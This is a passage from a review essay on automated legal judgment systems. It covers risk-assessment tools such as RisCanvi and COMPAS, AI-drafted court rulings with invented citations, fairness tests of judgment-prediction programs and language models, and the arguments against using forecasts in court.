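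Such a low override rate limits how many mistakes people can correct, and RisCanvi makes many. *Informe Tiresias* (Dribia Data Research, 2024), an audit of the algorithm, found that the full version missed 81 per cent of the people who went on to reoffend, rating them below high risk. It wrongly rated only about 6 per cent of those who did not reoffend as high risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that the tool missed 84 per cent of reoffenders among people released in 2019. If 40 of 100 prisoners reoffend and the tool misses 33 of them, staff who change five ratings can correct at most five of those mistakes.

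The audit counted a medium rating as a miss, although it is also a warning. Many people who reoffend look no different beforehand from people who don't, so no validator could have caught all 33. The 95 per cent figure is one official's estimate, and no published data supports it.

High agreement may not show deference either. Prison staff interview the prisoner and enter the answers to up to 43 questions, so the rating partly reflects their own opinions. Castillo Ocaranza, a co-author of the 2026 study, has written that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter without it, then agreement in 95 per cent of cases suggests that the tool changes their decisions, mostly in the prisoner's favour. A trial like Dane County's, with the rating hidden in half of the cases, could show whether it does.

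*El Estado algorítmico* is more pessimistic. It examines RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish police system that estimates the danger to victims of domestic violence, and argues that algorithmic efficiency weakens officials' ability to decide for themselves. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, so it describes the pressure on officials but does not measure how often they defer to the software. AlgorithmWatch reports that it would be very hard for prisoners to appeal against a RisCanvi rating, because judges treat the prison administration, not the software, as having made the decision. Prisoners therefore have little chance to find out whether officials deferred to the rating.

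### Warnings for judges who depart from the usual sentence

Some Chinese courts use software that shows judges how other courts decided similar cases and warns them if a proposed sentence falls outside the usual range. Judges can ignore a risk score without explanation, but they have to respond to this warning and may have to justify the sentence to a senior colleague.

A warning is useful when a judge makes a mistake, such as misreading the amount stolen, or is much harsher than other judges. In many countries, judges differ enough to make such warnings attractive. But a case can also fall outside the range because it is unusual. A woman who stole medicine for a sick child may deserve less than the lowest sentence in the range, and she needs a judge willing to override the warning.

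The range of sentences can also narrow over time. If judges respond to warnings by moving their sentences towards the middle, the next version of the software will learn from those sentences and warn about smaller departures than before. Judges would agree more each year, but that would not show that their sentences were any fairer.

### Errors that reached signed orders

A risk score is a small addition to a file that the judge reads anyway, whereas a language model's draft can replace that reading. The draft looks like a lawyer's writing, and any made-up citations look real until someone searches for them.

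In July 2025 two US federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors, including quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges explained that a law school intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research and a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help with a draft. Both judges wrote that their rulings had gone out before the usual checks.

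The judges in these cases did not know that the software's output was there, so they did not weigh it against their own view. This failure differs from that of a judge who sees a score and trusts it too much. The errors got through only because nobody did a routine check, which would also have caught a careless intern's mistakes.

Two rulings don't show how often this happens. The lawyers in those cases were able to look up every citation and had good reason to. A self-represented litigant who loses because of an invented precedent is much less likely to notice, so the number of known errors probably understates the total.

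### Lay people and the problem of spotting errors

Laboratory studies of risk prediction suggest that lay people do not follow software blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who saw the advice predicted better than people who did not, but still worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better by deferring more.

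Those participants were judging strangers and had no stake in the cases. People with a dispute of their own may want to hear that they will win, and they usually have no second opinion to compare with the chatbot's. Fewer than a fifth of the accounts that Owens and colleagues collected from Reddit described any check on the AI's output.

A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each for a verdict and a confidence score out of ten. Meta AI, which they used through WhatsApp, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of nine or more on 31.7 per cent of the problems, Perplexity on 15 per cent and ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 on 6.7 per cent.

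The errors clustered where the law had changed. On the ten problems involving a 2018 reform and related recent law, accuracy fell to 70 per cent for ChatGPT and 50 per cent for Meta AI. A lay user would have no reason to suspect that an answer was out of date. The researchers had told the software to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, much as people do when they ask a chatbot for a straight answer, and this may have raised the scores.

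The team also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. John and colleagues interpret this as people learning to check after a bad experience. It is equally possible that students who check more citations find more of the fakes. The students were volunteers describing their own habits, and the team did not test whether they could spot an error.

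Lay users are less able to override a wrong output than the hotline workers, who knew their job and had heard the call. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether a notice is valid has the notice but doesn't know the law, so she can correct the chatbot about her flat but not about the statute.

### What might reduce wrong deference

Links to evidence reduce the effort of checking, which may be one reason why the students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes. Links help little with a prediction such as "60 per cent likely to win", because there is no source page to check it against.

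A court could also ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the output. This should weaken anchoring and let the court see when the software changed a judge's mind and whether the change was for the better. In the 100-case example, it would help protect the 12 cases that only the judge gets right. But people might then stick to their first answer, even in the 17 cases that only the tool gets right. The participants who changed just 7 per cent of their predictions suggest that this is a real risk. Writing two decisions also takes time, so this approach suits bail and sentencing better than routine research.

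Training can change how people use a tool, as it did for Pakistan's judges. Of the Indian law students, 81.6 per cent knew that citing an invented case could put them in contempt of court, but knowing this does not teach them how to check for one, and 71.1 per cent had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

Feedback might do more than a course, since it improved the volunteers' predictions in Lin and colleagues' experiments. A court could tell each judge how their overrides turned out, but only for people the judge released against the tool's advice, not for those the judge jailed against it. A judge who is too strict could therefore go on believing that the decisions to jail were right.

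Software can also show more clearly how uncertain its ratings are. Singh and Castillo built 78 versions of a scoring rule for Catalan prisoners, all with similar accuracy, and found that the versions disagreed about roughly 30 per cent of the people in their test. Staff who see only one rating cannot tell whether it would have been different had the prison installed another version. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any version produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person whose liberty is at stake.

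Among people released in 2019, this rule missed 31 per cent of those who reoffended, far fewer than RisCanvi did. But it wrongly flagged 28 per cent of those who did not reoffend, compared with 5 per cent for RisCanvi. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with prison staff. Staff might trust a rating more, and so have even less reason to change it, if they knew that the software had already given the prisoner the benefit of the doubt.

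## Are the outputs fair to different groups of people?

An automated legal judgment system can be unfair to a group of people without anyone intending it, and it can pass one reasonable test of fairness while failing another. Researchers have found differences between groups in risk scores, forecasts of judgments and the sentences that language models propose. Some of these differences are large, though researchers have removed a few.

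### How unfairness gets in

A program that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudices that shaped them. If judges have given rural migrants longer sentences than city dwellers for the same crime, a program trained on their judgments will predict longer sentences for migrants. Programs that produce risk scores usually learn from arrest records, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

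The importance of prejudice in a system's predictions depends on how they are used. A defendant deciding whether to appeal wants to know what the court will do, even if prejudice affects its decision. But a judge who receives the same prediction as a recommendation may repeat that prejudice in sentencing another defendant, and the sentence then becomes training data for the system's next version.

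Removing sensitive details does not solve the problem of unfair outputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that risk assessment tools leave out race, but a ZIP code can stand in for it. So can age, because Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out a trait can itself be unfair. They cite research showing that a tool that treats women like men may overstate women's risk of reoffending.

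Some groups also have few past cases to train a model on. One training set of about 60,000 Swiss judgments had only about 3,000 in Italian.

People without a lawyer usually submit weaker case files, so a program that treats every file alike can still reach worse results for them. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that judges see claimants without lawyers as less competent. A program trained on those judges' decisions could learn the same bias, which would add to the disadvantage.

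### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores with what they did afterwards. As Kapoor and colleagues report, the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as white ones.

Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, published a reply the same year. It argued that the scores had "predictive parity", meaning that people flagged as high risk reoffend at the same rate regardless of race.

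ProPublica based its complaint on how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the tool. Northpointe defended the tool with a different measure, the number of flagged people who reoffended.

Both claims can be true of the same tool, as the invented figures below show. Each group has 1,000 people. The tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

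| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. The cause is the difference in base rates. If b is the base rate, r the share of reoffenders that the tool catches and v the share of its flags that are right, then

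share of non-reoffenders flagged = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v.

The tool has the same r and v in both groups, but b/(1 − b) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

The developers could change the tool so that it still caught 60 per cent of reoffenders but wrongly flagged 25 per cent of non-reoffenders in each group. Its flags would then be right for 300 of the 425 people flagged in group A (71 per cent) and 120 of the 320 flagged in group B (37.5 per cent). A judge who treated every flag alike would detain people in group B on much weaker evidence. The conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable flags disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, but neither is likely.

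### What each measure leaves out

Equal predictive value lets a judge read a flag the same way for every defendant, but it doesn't account for how many harmless people in each group are flagged. With equal error rates, harmless people are equally likely to be flagged whatever their group, but a flag then indicates a different level of risk for each group. Choosing between these measures is a value judgment, as is choosing the cut-off.

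Both measures also depend on records of reoffending. If 500 people in each group reoffended, but the police caught all 500 in group A and only 200 in group B, the records would show exactly the base rates in the table, although the two groups had behaved identically. No calculation using those records alone could reveal this difference in policing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed hearings, which courts record regardless of police attention.

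A review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies reported worse prediction for defendants of colour. This is evidence against the claim that risk scores are useless for minorities. But the review judged fairness by predictive parity, and the tool in the table would pass that test even though it wrongly flags 40 per cent of harmless people in one group and 10 per cent in the other.

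A fair score does not guarantee fair decisions. In Virginia, judges who departed from the sentencing tool's advice tended to be more lenient towards some kinds of defendant, but they gave Black defendants longer sentences. In a laboratory study, advice from an algorithm reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. In the Dane County trial, however, showing judges the score did not significantly change their errors for any race or sex.

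### Are forecasts of judgments equally good for everyone?

Research on legal judgment prediction (LJP) usually reports one score for a whole dataset. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) reports scores by group. It tests programs trained on judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese criminal courts, and scores each program by F1, averaged across the possible outcomes. The table shows the widest gap between groups for each characteristic, on a scale from 0 to 100.

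| Court and characteristic | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| European Court: country accused | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2 | Other countries, 48.7 |
| European Court: applicant's age | 36 to 65, 59.7 | 35 or under, 46.2 |
| European Court: applicant's sex | Women, 60.6 | Men, 54.4 |
| Switzerland: area of law | Criminal, 83.4 | Public, 56.9 |
| Switzerland: language | French, 70.6 | Italian, 65.2 |
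| China: region | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 |
| China: defendant's sex | Men, 60.3 | Women, 60.1 |

The Chinese programs predicted how severe the sentence would be, the Swiss ones whether an appeal would succeed, and the European ones which human rights articles a country had violated.

A low score means that forecasts for a group are less reliable, not that they are unfavourable. The measure would not detect a program that was equally accurate for landlords and tenants but made most of its mistakes in the landlords' favour. All of these programs learned from finished judgments, so the scores are weak evidence about forecasts for open cases.

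A shortage of cases explains only some of the gaps. Women made up 8 per cent of defendants in the Chinese training data, but the program did as well for them as for men. The smallest group had the worst score in only four of the ten comparisons by Chalkidis and colleagues. Swiss public law had the most training cases of any area of law but the lowest score.

*An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022) examined the Italian gap more closely. An earlier program had scored 57.1 on Italian cases, against 68.5 on German and 70.2 on French. Better handling of documents of different lengths, along with other changes, raised the Italian score to 68.2. Adding machine translations of the German and French training cases, to make up for the shortage of Italian ones, raised it to 71.9, above the other two languages. The same approach did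 little for public law, where scores stayed below 60.

### Do Chinese courts sentence alike?

Forecasting programs can also reveal unequal treatment by the courts. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes two thefts in China of phones worth 4,000 yuan. One thief got six months in prison and a fine of 1,000 yuan, while the other, in a different region, got nine months and a fine of 4,000 yuan. Comparing such pairs by hand is slow, and people disagree about which cases are similar.

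Wang's group instead trained seven programs, each on judgments from a different region, as stand-ins for local judges. All seven predicted the prison term in the same cases. The researchers measured how much the programs' predictions differed from one another, relative to the variation in real sentences. A score of 0 would mean that the programs always agreed.

For traffic offences the spread was 0.55. When the researchers split one region's cases at random into seven groups and repeated the exercise, it was 0.13, so most of the disagreement came from real differences between regions. For theft the figures were 0.38 and 0.26, so the regional effect was much smaller. Regions disagreed most about minor crimes, and the disagreement hardly changed between 2013 and 2018.

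Wang and colleagues also compared a program trained on male defendants' cases with one trained on female defendants' cases. The spread was 0.25 for traffic offences and 0.22 for theft, and they concluded that differences by sex were much smaller than those by region. Chalkidis and colleagues later described the study as finding severe gaps between the sexes, but it does not report that. However, comparing the spread between the sexes with the spread across regions understates the role of sex, because two predictions drawn from the same range spread about a third less, on average, than seven do. For theft, the effects of sex and region may therefore be similar.

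The study then tested ways to make the programs agree. The most successful was to have them learn to read case descriptions from all regions' judgments together but learn sentencing separately. For theft, this cut the spread in the main model from 0.38 to 0.06 and reduced its average error from 6.7 months to 5.2. A method that forced the program to ignore regional differences also narrowed the spread, but its average error rose to 7.4 months. Fairness and accuracy therefore do not always conflict, although making the programs more consistent across regions does not make the courts' own sentences more consistent.

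### Do language models favour some people?

Hu and colleagues tested 16 language models for bias by changing single details in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and asking the models for the prison term. The details included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's characteristics and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The changes produced 177,100 versions. The researchers left out crimes for which a detail was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case.

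Altering a detail that should not matter changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases on average, even with the models' randomness setting at its lowest. Random variation could explain some of these changes, so the researchers also looked for shifts in a consistent direction. They tested 96 altered details for each model, and about ten would appear significant at the 10 per cent level by chance. Fourteen of 15 models had significantly more of these shifts than chance would produce. The defendant's wealth affected the sentence in 10 of 13 models. Where the defendant's sex had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences. Where rural household registration had an effect, it tended to lengthen the sentence. Other research has found both patterns among human judges.

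More accurate models also showed more bias, as one would expect if they had learned real sentencing patterns more thoroughly. None of the models sentenced well, since their sentences differed from the real ones by nearly 65 months on average. Most were small or medium-sized models that did not reason step by step, and all are now outdated. Newer models in the study were no fairer than older ones, but that does not show how today's far stronger models would do. The counts measure only how often bias was detectable and leave out how many months it added.

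A smaller test suggests that models reduce some human biases and increase others. In March 2026, Liu gave five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, short cases that differed in only one detail, and ran each up to 30 times to get ten usable answers.

| Detail changed | People in earlier studies | The models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Rate the student's character 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
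| A famous company discriminates, not an ordinary one | Award 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3.1 times as much |
| A doctor embezzles, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| An expert on the defendant's sanity comes from Ohio State, not Yale | Rate a death sentence 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The first row shows the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people think better of someone's character because something bad happened to them. The models showed it at least as strongly as people did. People in the earlier research also thought less of a victim of sexual assault who had at first consented to intimacy, but none of the models that answered did.

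The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from other studies with different cases. Ten answers per case is a small sample when the awards vary widely, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer to several questions. The larger award against a famous company may partly reflect a reasonable guess that its staff earn more. The results also differ by task. In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o ignored a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant.

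Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different political views in controversial US criminal cases, and collected 432,000 decisions. An emotional statement from the defendant could lead to a harsher verdict, because the simulated jurors might take it as a sign of guilt. A juror's assigned political views also strongly affected severity. A court that let users choose its assistant's personality would therefore be letting that choice influence the sentence.

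### Mothers, fathers and a possible recording error

Lay people ask chatbots about family disputes, where the parent's sex is an obvious source of bias. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on an invented Czech divorce case, asking each how to divide the children's time. In each version, one parent had a problem such as heavy drinking, depression or violence towards the other parent. The parents were named Adam and Eve in half of the runs and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the rest, with 20 runs of each combination. The table shows the average share of time the models gave the parent with the problem.

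| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% |

Every model gave Eve more time than Adam. But Eve had also taken parental leave and earned less, so it is fairer to compare her with Parent 2, who had the same history. Llama gave Eve slightly less time than Parent 2, while GPT-5 nano and Gemini gave her three or four points more. The study included no significance tests, and differences this small could be due to chance.

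Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to show a much stronger bias. When the mother, Eve, was violent towards her partner, it gave her 68 per cent of the parenting time, compared with 27 per cent for a violent Adam and 30 per cent for a violent Parent 2. However, the model may sometimes have reported the other parent's share, since 68 is close to 100 minus 30 and the result for a parent who controlled the children's social contacts has the same pattern. This is hard to check because the researchers generally did not save the full answers.

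Even if the forecasts do favour mothers, that might make them more accurate. Czech law treats parents equally, but courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5 per cent of cases in 2024, down from 86.6 per cent in 2012. A father told that he will probably get less time than the law suggests may be better informed, but may also give up a claim that more and more fathers are winning.

### Why one clean test proves little

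The Default Assistant in Los Angeles passed a name-swapping test, the simplest test of bias, but the result may depend on the method. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of membership in the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Even the direction of the bias could depend on the signal. The paper also cites research that found models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. A tenant's own account of a dispute reveals far more about the tenant than a name does.

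Tests can also find bias that comes mostly from their design. Vohra and Ravikiran, whom the same paper cites, compared applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the names did. A court should therefore test an assistant on the kinds of documents the court handles and in the form its staff will use, with several signals of membership in each group.

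### Is a program's bias easier to correct than a judge's?

Supporters of these systems argue that any bias in them can at least be inspected. A researcher can give a program the same case 100 times with one detail changed, but a judge would notice the repetition. Economists can estimate bias across thousands of judges' decisions, as they did for bail in New York, but they can rarely show that bias affected a particular defendant. Liu cites evidence that training judges to reduce unconscious bias works for only a few hours or days.

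Developers can correct an unfair program by adjusting the training data to weaken its links with race or sex, adding a fairness requirement during training, or adjusting the scores afterwards. The Swiss and Chinese studies show that some gaps close without any loss of accuracy.

There is still no general remedy. Chalkidis and colleagues tried four training methods designed to protect the worst-served groups. None worked consistently across their datasets, and they often did no better than ordinary training. Developers also have to choose which measure of fairness to satisfy, because satisfying one can mean failing another.

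Correcting bias also requires access to the tool. Kapoor and colleagues complain that vendors treat the workings of their tools as trade secrets and that courts usually buy a standard product instead of building one for their own population. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works. A defendant can't point out a bias that only the vendor can measure, so the argument that software is easier to inspect is strongest for tools that outsiders can run and test. Courts therefore have good reason to insist on outside testing before buying a tool.

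### Tenants, borrowers and the companies they face

Fairness between the two sides of a dispute has received much less attention than fairness between races or sexes. Chalkidis and colleagues come closest to measuring it. Their programs scored 74.9 on US Supreme Court cases in which the party responding to the appeal was a person, and 81.1 on cases in which it was an organisation. But the programs were sorting cases by topic, so the gap does not show that they would favour organisations when deciding who should win.

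Even a neutral forecast that is equally accurate for both sides is more useful to a large company than to an individual. Suppose a landlord has 100 separate disputes with tenants, each worth 4,000, and a reliable tool gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning each one. The landlord can expect to win about 60, and almost certainly between 50 and 70, so it can plan its budget and settlement offers around that. Each tenant has only one dispute and will pay either 4,000 or nothing, so a tenant cannot rely on the average.

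Large companies may also have better tools. Harašta and colleagues describe two tiers of legal AI, in which most people use general chatbots and a few have specialised systems with safeguards and consistency checks. They also cite research in which the amount and order of evidence affected models' predictions. If a court's assistant has that weakness, a lender that files 60 well-organised pages has an advantage over a borrower who files two, even when the borrower has the stronger case.

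A company with many cases can go further and test what affects the software's decisions. Kapoor and colleagues report that changing only the order of the examples in a prompt can shift a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A lender could run hundreds of versions of its standard claim through a similar model and file the one that does best. No study has shown that companies do this to courts, but it would cost little and be hard to detect. A borrower can use a chatbot to polish a reply, but Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting had more citations and were dismissed more often.

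Courts could check whether an assistant's recommendation depends on who writes up the case, much as researchers check for bias based on people's names. They could take real disputes, have a lawyer and a lay person each write up the same facts, and see whether the recommendation changes.

The choice of task can matter as much as the quality of the software. Each real defect that the Default Assistant finds in a debt buyer's papers helps a defendant who isn't there, but a tool that helped debt buyers prepare their claims would mostly help them win more default judgments.

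## Would an accurate and fair system still be objectionable in court?

Some critics would object to automated legal judgment systems in court even if the systems rarely made mistakes and treated every group alike. They argue that a forecast is the wrong kind of information for deciding a case, that judges have to develop the law as well as apply it, and that courts owe people a hearing and reasons for the decision. The strength of these objections depends on whether a tenant, a court clerk or a judge is using the system.

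### What a forecast tells a judge about one case

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that judges should not use software that only predicts how a case will end. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A program's accuracy is the share of test cases in which it predicted the court's decision.
2. That share is also the probability for a particular case only if we know nothing else relevant about the case.
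3. The judge always knows more about the case than the program's prediction.
4. So if a program is right 85 per cent of the time, it does not follow that a competent judge has an 85 per cent chance of deciding this case as predicted.
5. Judges must decide on legal grounds, and a bare prediction does not contain any.

*What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?* (Prakken, 2024) illustrates the second and third steps. If 98 per cent of Italians eat pasta every week and all we know about Claudia is that she is Italian, 98 per cent is a sensible estimate of the probability that she does too, but not once we learn that she has a pasta allergy.

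A single accuracy figure can also hide the difference between clear and hard cases. Suppose that 70 of 100 cases are clear and 30 are hard, and a program gets all the clear ones and 15 of the hard ones right. Its accuracy is 85 per cent, but on the hard cases it does no better than a coin toss. The judge has to study a case to find out whether it is hard, and by then has little need of the forecast. Some programs separate the two kinds, as the lawsuit model of Lera and colleagues did with its most confident forecasts. Bex and Prakken rightly reply that a program's stated confidence may not match its real accuracy, but researchers can test whether it does.

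The argument shows that 85 per cent is the wrong number for this case, but not that the prediction is worthless as evidence. Claudia's allergy makes the statistic irrelevant, whereas a judge's extra knowledge may be slight or misleading. For example, the model that imitated New York's bail judges outperformed them with less information.

Bex and Prakken partly accept this in a companion paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* They see no objection in principle to judges always following a program if this led to fewer mistakes in the long run and if that were the aim of the courts. A bank reasons this way when it grants loans, because it cares about total losses and not about fairness to each customer. But they think that legal procedure mostly aims at justice in the individual case.

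A system that makes fewer mistakes overall gives more individuals the right decision, so the contrast between overall accuracy and justice for individuals seems too sharp. But a judge who always followed the system would never consider an unusual fact that should decide a particular case, and the person who raised it could fairly complain that nobody had listened.

### The doctor and the second look

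Doctors consult programs that recognise skin cancer better than they do, but Bex and Prakken argue that this is a poor analogy for giving judges programs that predict judgments. The doctor and the skin cancer program perform the same task, and a laboratory can check both by examining the cells. A program that predicts judgments performs a different task from the judge. It resembles a program that predicts what a doctor will diagnose, whose prediction counts as correct if it matches the doctor's diagnosis, even when that diagnosis is wrong.

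This reply works against forecasts of judgments but not against risk assessment tools, because the judge and the tool both predict the same fact, whether the defendant will reoffend. In *The legal prediction industry* (2020), Bex and Prakken call such tools "algorithmic experts" and do not fundamentally object to them, as long as the judge knows enough about their quality. But the pasta example also applies to risk scores, since a judge may know something about the defendant that the score leaves out. Bex and Prakken's main objection to forecasts of judgments must therefore be the lack of legal reasons.

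A judge may properly consider that a defendant would lose his job if imprisoned. A program might find that employment correlates with home address and rely on the address instead. But no court could justify imprisoning one offender and sparing his accomplice because the first lives in the Bronx and the second on the Upper East Side.

In a more modest proposal, the judge decides first, then sees the program's forecast and rereads the file if the two differ. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) reports that a 2019 paper on predicting Chinese prison terms suggested other judges could use its model to check a ruling in this way. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of a judge's 100 draft decisions are wrong, and the program disagrees with six of those and with 18 of the 90 sound ones. Six of the 24 decisions the judge reviews would be wrong, or one in four,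 compared with one in ten if the judge picked files at random. The program doesn't need to give legal reasons for its forecast, because the judge finds them in the file.

The benefit disappears if the judge always defers to the forecast, which would correct six decisions and make 18 correct ones wrong. A forecast would also rarely expose a mistake that most judges make. Prakken recalls a Dutch judge who predicted in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they departed from an algorithm's prediction, and that those who departed too often would "have a problem". Using a forecast to prompt a second look is defensible only while a judge can ignore it without having to explain why.

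### Judges make law as well as apply it

In common law countries such as England, the United States and India, a court's ruling can bind later courts in similar cases, so judges help make the law. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) bases its main objection to automation on this role. Judges who make law have to respond to changes in society and morality, and they answer to the public for the result. A program trained on past rulings learns the values of the past. The paper therefore argues that it should not replace these judges, even if it predicts their decisions well.

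When a claim succeeds, the law expands to cover its facts, and when a claim fails, the law narrows to exclude them. Prediction research has often overlooked this second kind of lawmaking. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, 2022) tested a standard model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 75 at predicting which rights the court would find violated, but only 10 at predicting which claims it would reject, where random guessing scored 11. A model built around the rule that a court decides only what a party has claimed reached 24 on rejected claims. These models were small by today's standards, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how a program can look accurate while missing much of what courts do.

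The objection is strongest against replacing judges entirely. Valvoda and colleagues describe proposals in which a few policymakers would set goals, such as cutting traffic accidents by 40 per cent, and software would write and apply the rules with little chance of appeal. They also describe a mixed system in which software decides cases in the lowest courts and human judges hear the appeals. Most debt claims make no new law, so the mixed system avoids much of the problem. But new law often starts with an ordinary case in which someone argues that the usual rule should not apply. In Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment, GPT-5 did not avoid a limit on damages that Kansas's supreme court later struck down, but many judges did.

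Software that assists judges can also slow changes in the law. Turning a rule into software fixes one interpretation of it, so a judge who comes to prefer another must depart from the tool in every case or persuade someone to rewrite it. The common law already favours past decisions, and Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that this added obstacle could make the law stagnant and reduce the courts' legitimacy.

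The strength of the barrier depends on the system's design. If judges in Los Angeles decide to demand better evidence of a debt, programmers can change one item on the Default Assistant's list of requirements. A model trained on thousands of judgments is harder to correct, because no judgments under the new rule exist yet. General language models fall in between. A court can give a language model the text of a new statute, but the chatbots that John and colleagues tested did worst where the law had recently changed.

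Central software could also make the law change too quickly. Valvoda and colleagues warn that a flawed precedent could reach every court before anyone had time to challenge it, which would be especially damaging in areas such as land and contract law. If every court used the same program, whoever controlled it would have a power that no single judge has now.

Valvoda and colleagues expect these dangers to remain even if software performs legal tasks as well as people do. They are more comfortable with automating lawyers' work, because lawyers do not make binding rules, their clients can go elsewhere, and competing firms are unlikely to all use the same tool. That last protection would weaken if one or two companies dominated the market.

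### A hearing and reasons that a person can contest

The third objection concerns what a court owes the parties. A person who may lose money or liberty should be able to put their case to someone with the power to respond to it, and the losing side should receive the reasons for the decision so that it can challenge them. If software decides alone, nobody has heard the case, and the explanation it gives may not be the real basis for the result.

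Parties can agree to give up some of what a human judge provides. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges But It Can't Replace Them Yet*, Lat describes waiting months to contest a minor ticket and says an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" would have been acceptable. Lat suggests a pilot in which both sides could agree to an AI ruling and appeal to a human judge. This answers the objection for small disputes if both sides agree freely. A tenant does not agree very freely if the alternative is a two-year wait for a judge, or if the lease requires accepting an AI ruling.

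Giving reasons for decisions is a harder problem, because a system's stated reasons may differ from what determined its decision. Current language models write fluent opinions, so Valvoda and colleagues' claim that legal language models could not explain their decisions is out of date. But a forecasting program might rely on the record of the plaintiff's law firm, and a language model could then write a legal justification that never mentions it. Even when one model produces both the decision and the reasons, the reasons are more generated text and may leave out what influenced the decision. For example, a model that gives poorer defendants longer sentences may not mention poverty in its opinions. Bex and Prakken add that accurate predictions do not show that the accompanying explanations are legally sound. Legal experts would have to rate the explanations, and experiments would have to show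 that judges decide better with them.

Whether this matters depends on what the reasons are for:

- **Challenging the law or the facts.** An appeal court can check whether the stated reasons are correct and support the result, whoever or whatever wrote them. Reasons written by a language model can serve this purpose.
- **Discovering an improper ground.** Generated reasons are unreliable for this, but so are human ones, as the war-crimes experiment suggested.
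- **Holding someone responsible.** A judge who signs an opinion can be expected to apply the same reasoning to the next case. A language model can write an equally fluent opinion for the other side on request.

A party could in principle test whether software relies on an improper ground by changing one detail of a case, as researchers do, but courts have not always given people the access they would need. Valvoda and colleagues criticise the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS. The defendant argued that the tool's secret formula prevented him from challenging its scientific validity, but the court rejected the argument because the data that went into the score were public.

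Reasons written by a language model can therefore satisfy a court's duty to give reasons if the judge has already reached a decision, confirms that the text gives the actual grounds for it, and signs it. They do not if the judge asks for the result and the reasons together, as some of the Pakistani judges did with JudgeGPT. It is uncertain whether a judge who has decided may ask the software to write up the decision, because the draft may contain a better argument than the one that persuaded the judge, and signing it would hide the real ground from the losing side.

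### Should researchers stop predicting judgments?

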